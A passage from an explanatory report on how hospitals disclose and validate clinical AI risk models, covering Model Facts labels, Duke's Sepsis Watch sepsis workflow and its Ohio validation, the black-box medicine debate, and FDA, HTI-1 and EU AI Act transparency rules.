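| Warnings | Do not copy another hospital's alert threshold. Ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count. The performance figures leave out 30% of septic patients for this reason |
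| Effect on patients' survival | Not established |
| Stop using if | For the hospital to decide |

The outcome line may be the most valuable on the page, because it would have shown which labels Epic's first version and the care-management score were trained to predict.

The performance rows are useful even when empty. An accurate label for Epic's first version in 2018 would have shown the company's own AUROC and left several rows for local patients blank. A nurse could have seen from the blank rows that nobody had tested the model at her hospital.

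But the template would not have revealed some of the faults. Its performance table has no column for calibration, although Sendak, Gao and colleagues criticise the AUROC for not measuring it. The table also has no rows for sex or race, so a hospital could fill in every cell for the kidney-injury model without revealing that the model worked less well for women with severe injury. Such results could go in the fairness sections, but only as free text.

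The label also needs to be tested, as explanations have been. Sendak, Gao and colleagues say that their label requires rigorous evaluation and is not ready for immediate adoption. They note that researchers tested similar "Drug Facts" boxes for medicines in several randomised trials. A comparable trial of the label would measure whether it helped clinicians reject wrong advice. Without one, nobody can rule out that an official-looking page makes people trust the score more.

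### What clinicians ask to know

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They all looked at three documents: a Model Facts label, a more technical "model card" meant for developers, and a report that followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for journal articles about prediction models.

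Most clinicians wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients there were and whom the developers had left out. One wanted to know about exclusions such as pregnancy or obesity, because doctors lose sight of these in daily practice. The worry is realistic. Mingels cites a case of people using the INFLUENCE tool to guide the first treatment of breast cancer, although its developers had designed it to predict recurrence in women who had already finished treatment.

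Clinicians found the AUROC hard to use. One said that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still be poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity did not suit the question. Several wanted to know when a prediction was "good enough" to act on, which is a medical judgement that cannot be read from a performance table.

They liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least. But they thought the label left out the size of the training data, the exclusions and the balance of patient types. The 2025 template includes the exclusions but still has no field for the number of training patients.

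Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope, or at least show a warning. Clinicians were divided. Some expected colleagues to ignore another pop-up, and one said a doctor should decide, because a fit 72-year-old might suit a model better than her age implied.

This sample is small and probably enthusiastic. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, and all eight worked in specialist centres. They also described what they wanted, which may not help them catch errors. Knowing the training population, for example, is a weak substitute for a local test. The kidney-injury model performed much better on women in Michigan than on women veterans even after Cao and colleagues matched the two groups, so a doctor comparing them by eye could have been falsely reassured.

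### An opaque model with a telephone call

Duke's sepsis model is the most detailed example of a hospital relying on tests and staff roles instead of explanations. Sepsis Watch went live in Duke University Hospital's emergency department in November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, like DeepMind's kidney-injury model, and its developers did not try to explain its scores. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons: users could not reliably follow such a network even with the available explanation methods, and the recommended treatment for sepsis is largely the same whatever caused it.

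An earlier warning system at Duke had failed. For some patients its pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The new team therefore gave the screen to one nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The process runs as follows:

1. The network scores every adult in the department each hour.
2. Patients with a score above 60% appear on the nurse's tablet in red. About one in five of them will develop sepsis. Patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black.
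3. The nurse telephones the emergency doctor about every red or black patient.
4. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse cannot make that decision.
5. If the doctor says yes, the nurse uses the tablet to check that staff complete each step of the treatment.

Before the launch, the model ran silently for three months. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that senior clinicians checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay. The delay let them see what had happened to the patient, which a nurse on one shift often can't. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers then met monthly, and the team presented the model's failures as well as its successes at staff meetings.

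The Model Facts sheet for Sepsis Watch includes warnings that nobody had tested the model in intensive care, that it was trained to find only a patient's first episode of sepsis, and that it is "not interpretable". But emergency doctors received a phone call and did not see the tablet, so the sheet could help them only if someone gave it to them separately.

This approach took Duke's staff about 8,000 hours, not counting the time of students and trainees. DIHI claims that the hospital has since doubled its compliance with the treatment steps due within three hours of sepsis, as reported to Medicare. That cannot refer to the measure in the 2020 paper, because staff had already given antibiotics, measured lactate and taken a blood culture in time for 51% of patients, and a rate of 51% cannot double. The claim also rests on a comparison of two periods by the people who built the system. Duke's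 doctors believed that most failures came from missed later steps rather than late detection, so if care did improve, the nurse's follow-up calls may have contributed as much as the predictions.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. They concluded that it performed well with little variation between sites. The AUROCs support this, but the figures that matter to staff, reported in the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, vary much more from site to site.

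| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Sensitivity at a PPV of 20% | 76.2% | 70.9% | 27.0% | 61.2% |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 23.9% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Average warning at a PPV of 20% | 4.1 hours | 3.8 hours | 5.1 hours | 3.6 hours |

Green, which has no hospital attached, had the highest AUROC but the worst figures in the next two rows. If its staff required one in five alerts to be correct, the model would miss nearly three-quarters of septic patients. The most likely reason is that sepsis was rarer there, as on the second of the two example wards. The Model Facts template includes both of these measures, which here show a difference that the AUROC does not.

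The workload is less certain. The preprint gives an average of 7 alerts a day at Akron City at a PPV of 20%, but also 29 a day at a threshold with the same PPV and a sensitivity of 84%. If sepsis was as common at Akron City as across the four departments, the average of 7 should be about 21, so it is not a reliable basis for planning staffing.

The AUROCs may also be too high. The model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, and the study's definition of sepsis requires an order for a blood culture. Valan and colleagues counted scores until a patient met that definition rather than stopping at a doctor's first order, so they could have counted scores from after a doctor had begun to test for or treat sepsis. Kamran and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter with the first version of Epic's model. The model's developers and staff of Cohere Med, the company that licensed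 it, were among the Ohio study's authors. The study used old records, so no one acted on the scores, and it cannot show whether the nurse and the telephone would work as well in Ohio.

### Aspirin, lithium and local results

The philosopher Alex John London defended this order of priorities in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Because patients got better, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and used lithium to stabilise mood without understanding why it worked.

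London starts from the fact that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong. A convincing account of how a treatment works is therefore poor evidence that it does work, while careful measurement of results can be good evidence even without such an account. Requiring models to be explainable would hold them to a standard that doctors don't apply to drugs, and could leave patients with less accurate models. London would still use each model only for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

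Sendak, Futoma and colleagues make a similar comparison with laboratory tests. A doctor who orders a blood test knows its sensitivity and specificity, but often doesn't know how the laboratory produces the result. Regulators check that the test is reliable, which allows the doctor to ignore the details.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug's effect carries over between hospitals more reliably than a model's. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule everywhere and acts on much the same human biology. A sepsis model's inputs depend on who orders tests, how quickly nurses enter vital signs and which patients the hospital treats. The second version of Epic's model needed a different alert threshold at each of the health systems that tested it. Once a vendor updates a model or a hospital retrains it, the model in use is also no longer the one tested in the earlier trial.

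Some drugs do work better in some places than in others. An antibiotic may fail in a city where bacteria have become resistant to it, so hospitals give doctors local data on resistance. Sendak, Gao and colleagues want model labels to work in the same way. The reply keeps London's standard of proof but requires each hospital to meet it again, so it doesn't revive the case for explanations.

Few sepsis models have met even the original standard, which is benefit to patients rather than AUROC. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients after the alerts began. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of the others. The trial is good evidence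 that one model sped up treatment in one hospital.

### The American test of independent review

US law doesn't generally require hospitals to publish any of this, but it gives developers a reason to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation. The FDA regulates software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out every chest X-ray model. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

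In its 2022 guidance, the FDA explained how a developer could meet the last condition. The software or its labelling should state the intended use and patients, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and which data it came from, and summarise the validation results. It should also show which facts about the patient led to the recommendation and which are missing, so that clinicians get both facts about the model and reasons for the particular recommendation. The agency excluded urgent warnings, such as sepsis alarms, from the exemption, partly because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for an alert and may over-rely on it.

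Duke's team had worked with regulatory officials before 2022 so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. That position seems harder to defend under the later guidance, because a doctor who receives the nurse's call can examine the patient independently but can't review the basis for the score.

The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient about what exempt software may recommend. In 2022 the agency expected the software to give a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Those conditions still include independent review, because the statute requires it and guidance cannot remove it.

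Under the test, a developer who can't show the basis for a recommendation can still legally sell the software but has to treat it as a device. The experiments on explanations suggest that the test depends too heavily on clinicians' ability to spot errors once they can see that basis. Clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that a model was relying on bone, but most of the harm from its biased advice remained.

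### Thirty-one facts in the records software

A second federal rule, HTI-1, comes closer to requiring a label. The Department of Health and Human Services certifies electronic records software, and the rule makes disclosure a condition of certification. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, vendors of this software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of the AI products they distribute since 1 January 2025. These include a model's purpose, inputs, training data, known risks, tests of validity and fairness, and plans for updates. Duke added fields for all of them to its template.

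The rule therefore applies to a sepsis model that Epic supplies, but not to one that a hospital builds for itself, as Duke did. Users must be able to reach the information through the records software, but it doesn't have to appear next to a score. The attributes include validity in local data, which was most often missing in the cases above. But a vendor may state that this information is not available, so a label can comply even if the hospital has never tested the model.

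In December 2025 the department proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source-attribute requirements. It is uncertain whether the department has finalized the change. HTI-1 applies until a final rule takes effect, so a hospital that depends on the 31 facts should check for one before it signs a contract. If the requirements are removed, vendors could still publish labels voluntarily. Fox's *CHAI launches open-source healthcare AI nutrition label model card* describes a template from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group. The group's chief executive says parts of the template go beyond the federal requirements.

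### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. A clinical risk model can be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, as software that guides diagnosis or treatment often does. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as emergency triage of patients or deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

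Article 13 requires the provider to give the organisation using the system instructions that cover its purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The system must also be transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output. The provider must describe any technical means of explaining the output "where applicable", but does not have to supply a reason for every score.

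Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article mentions automation bias, or over-reliance. The ChatGPT trial with trained physicians suggests that telling people about a bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision, not the clinician, a right to an explanation. A person who believes a decision significantly harms them can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the listed uses, so it might apply to a patient refused a place in a public care programme because of a score, but not to a patient whose sepsis a medical device missed. Even the first patient might learn only that the score predicted low need, and she would need to know the label to discover that it measured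 spending.

None of the main duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most sepsis models will therefore have until 2028. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the same list and seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027.

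The American and European rules differ in who must be given information about a model, but none requires hospitals to show that a model works on their own patients before staff use it.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it reach the bedside? | Does it demand local performance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA test of independent review | The clinician using the software | Yes, if the developer wants the exemption | No |
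| HTI-1 | Users of certified records software | They can look it up, but need not see it with a score | There is a field for it, which can say "not available" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital | Only if the hospital passes it on | No, only the provider's tested accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee the system | Yes, if they are the clinicians who use it | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | No, it comes after the decision | No |
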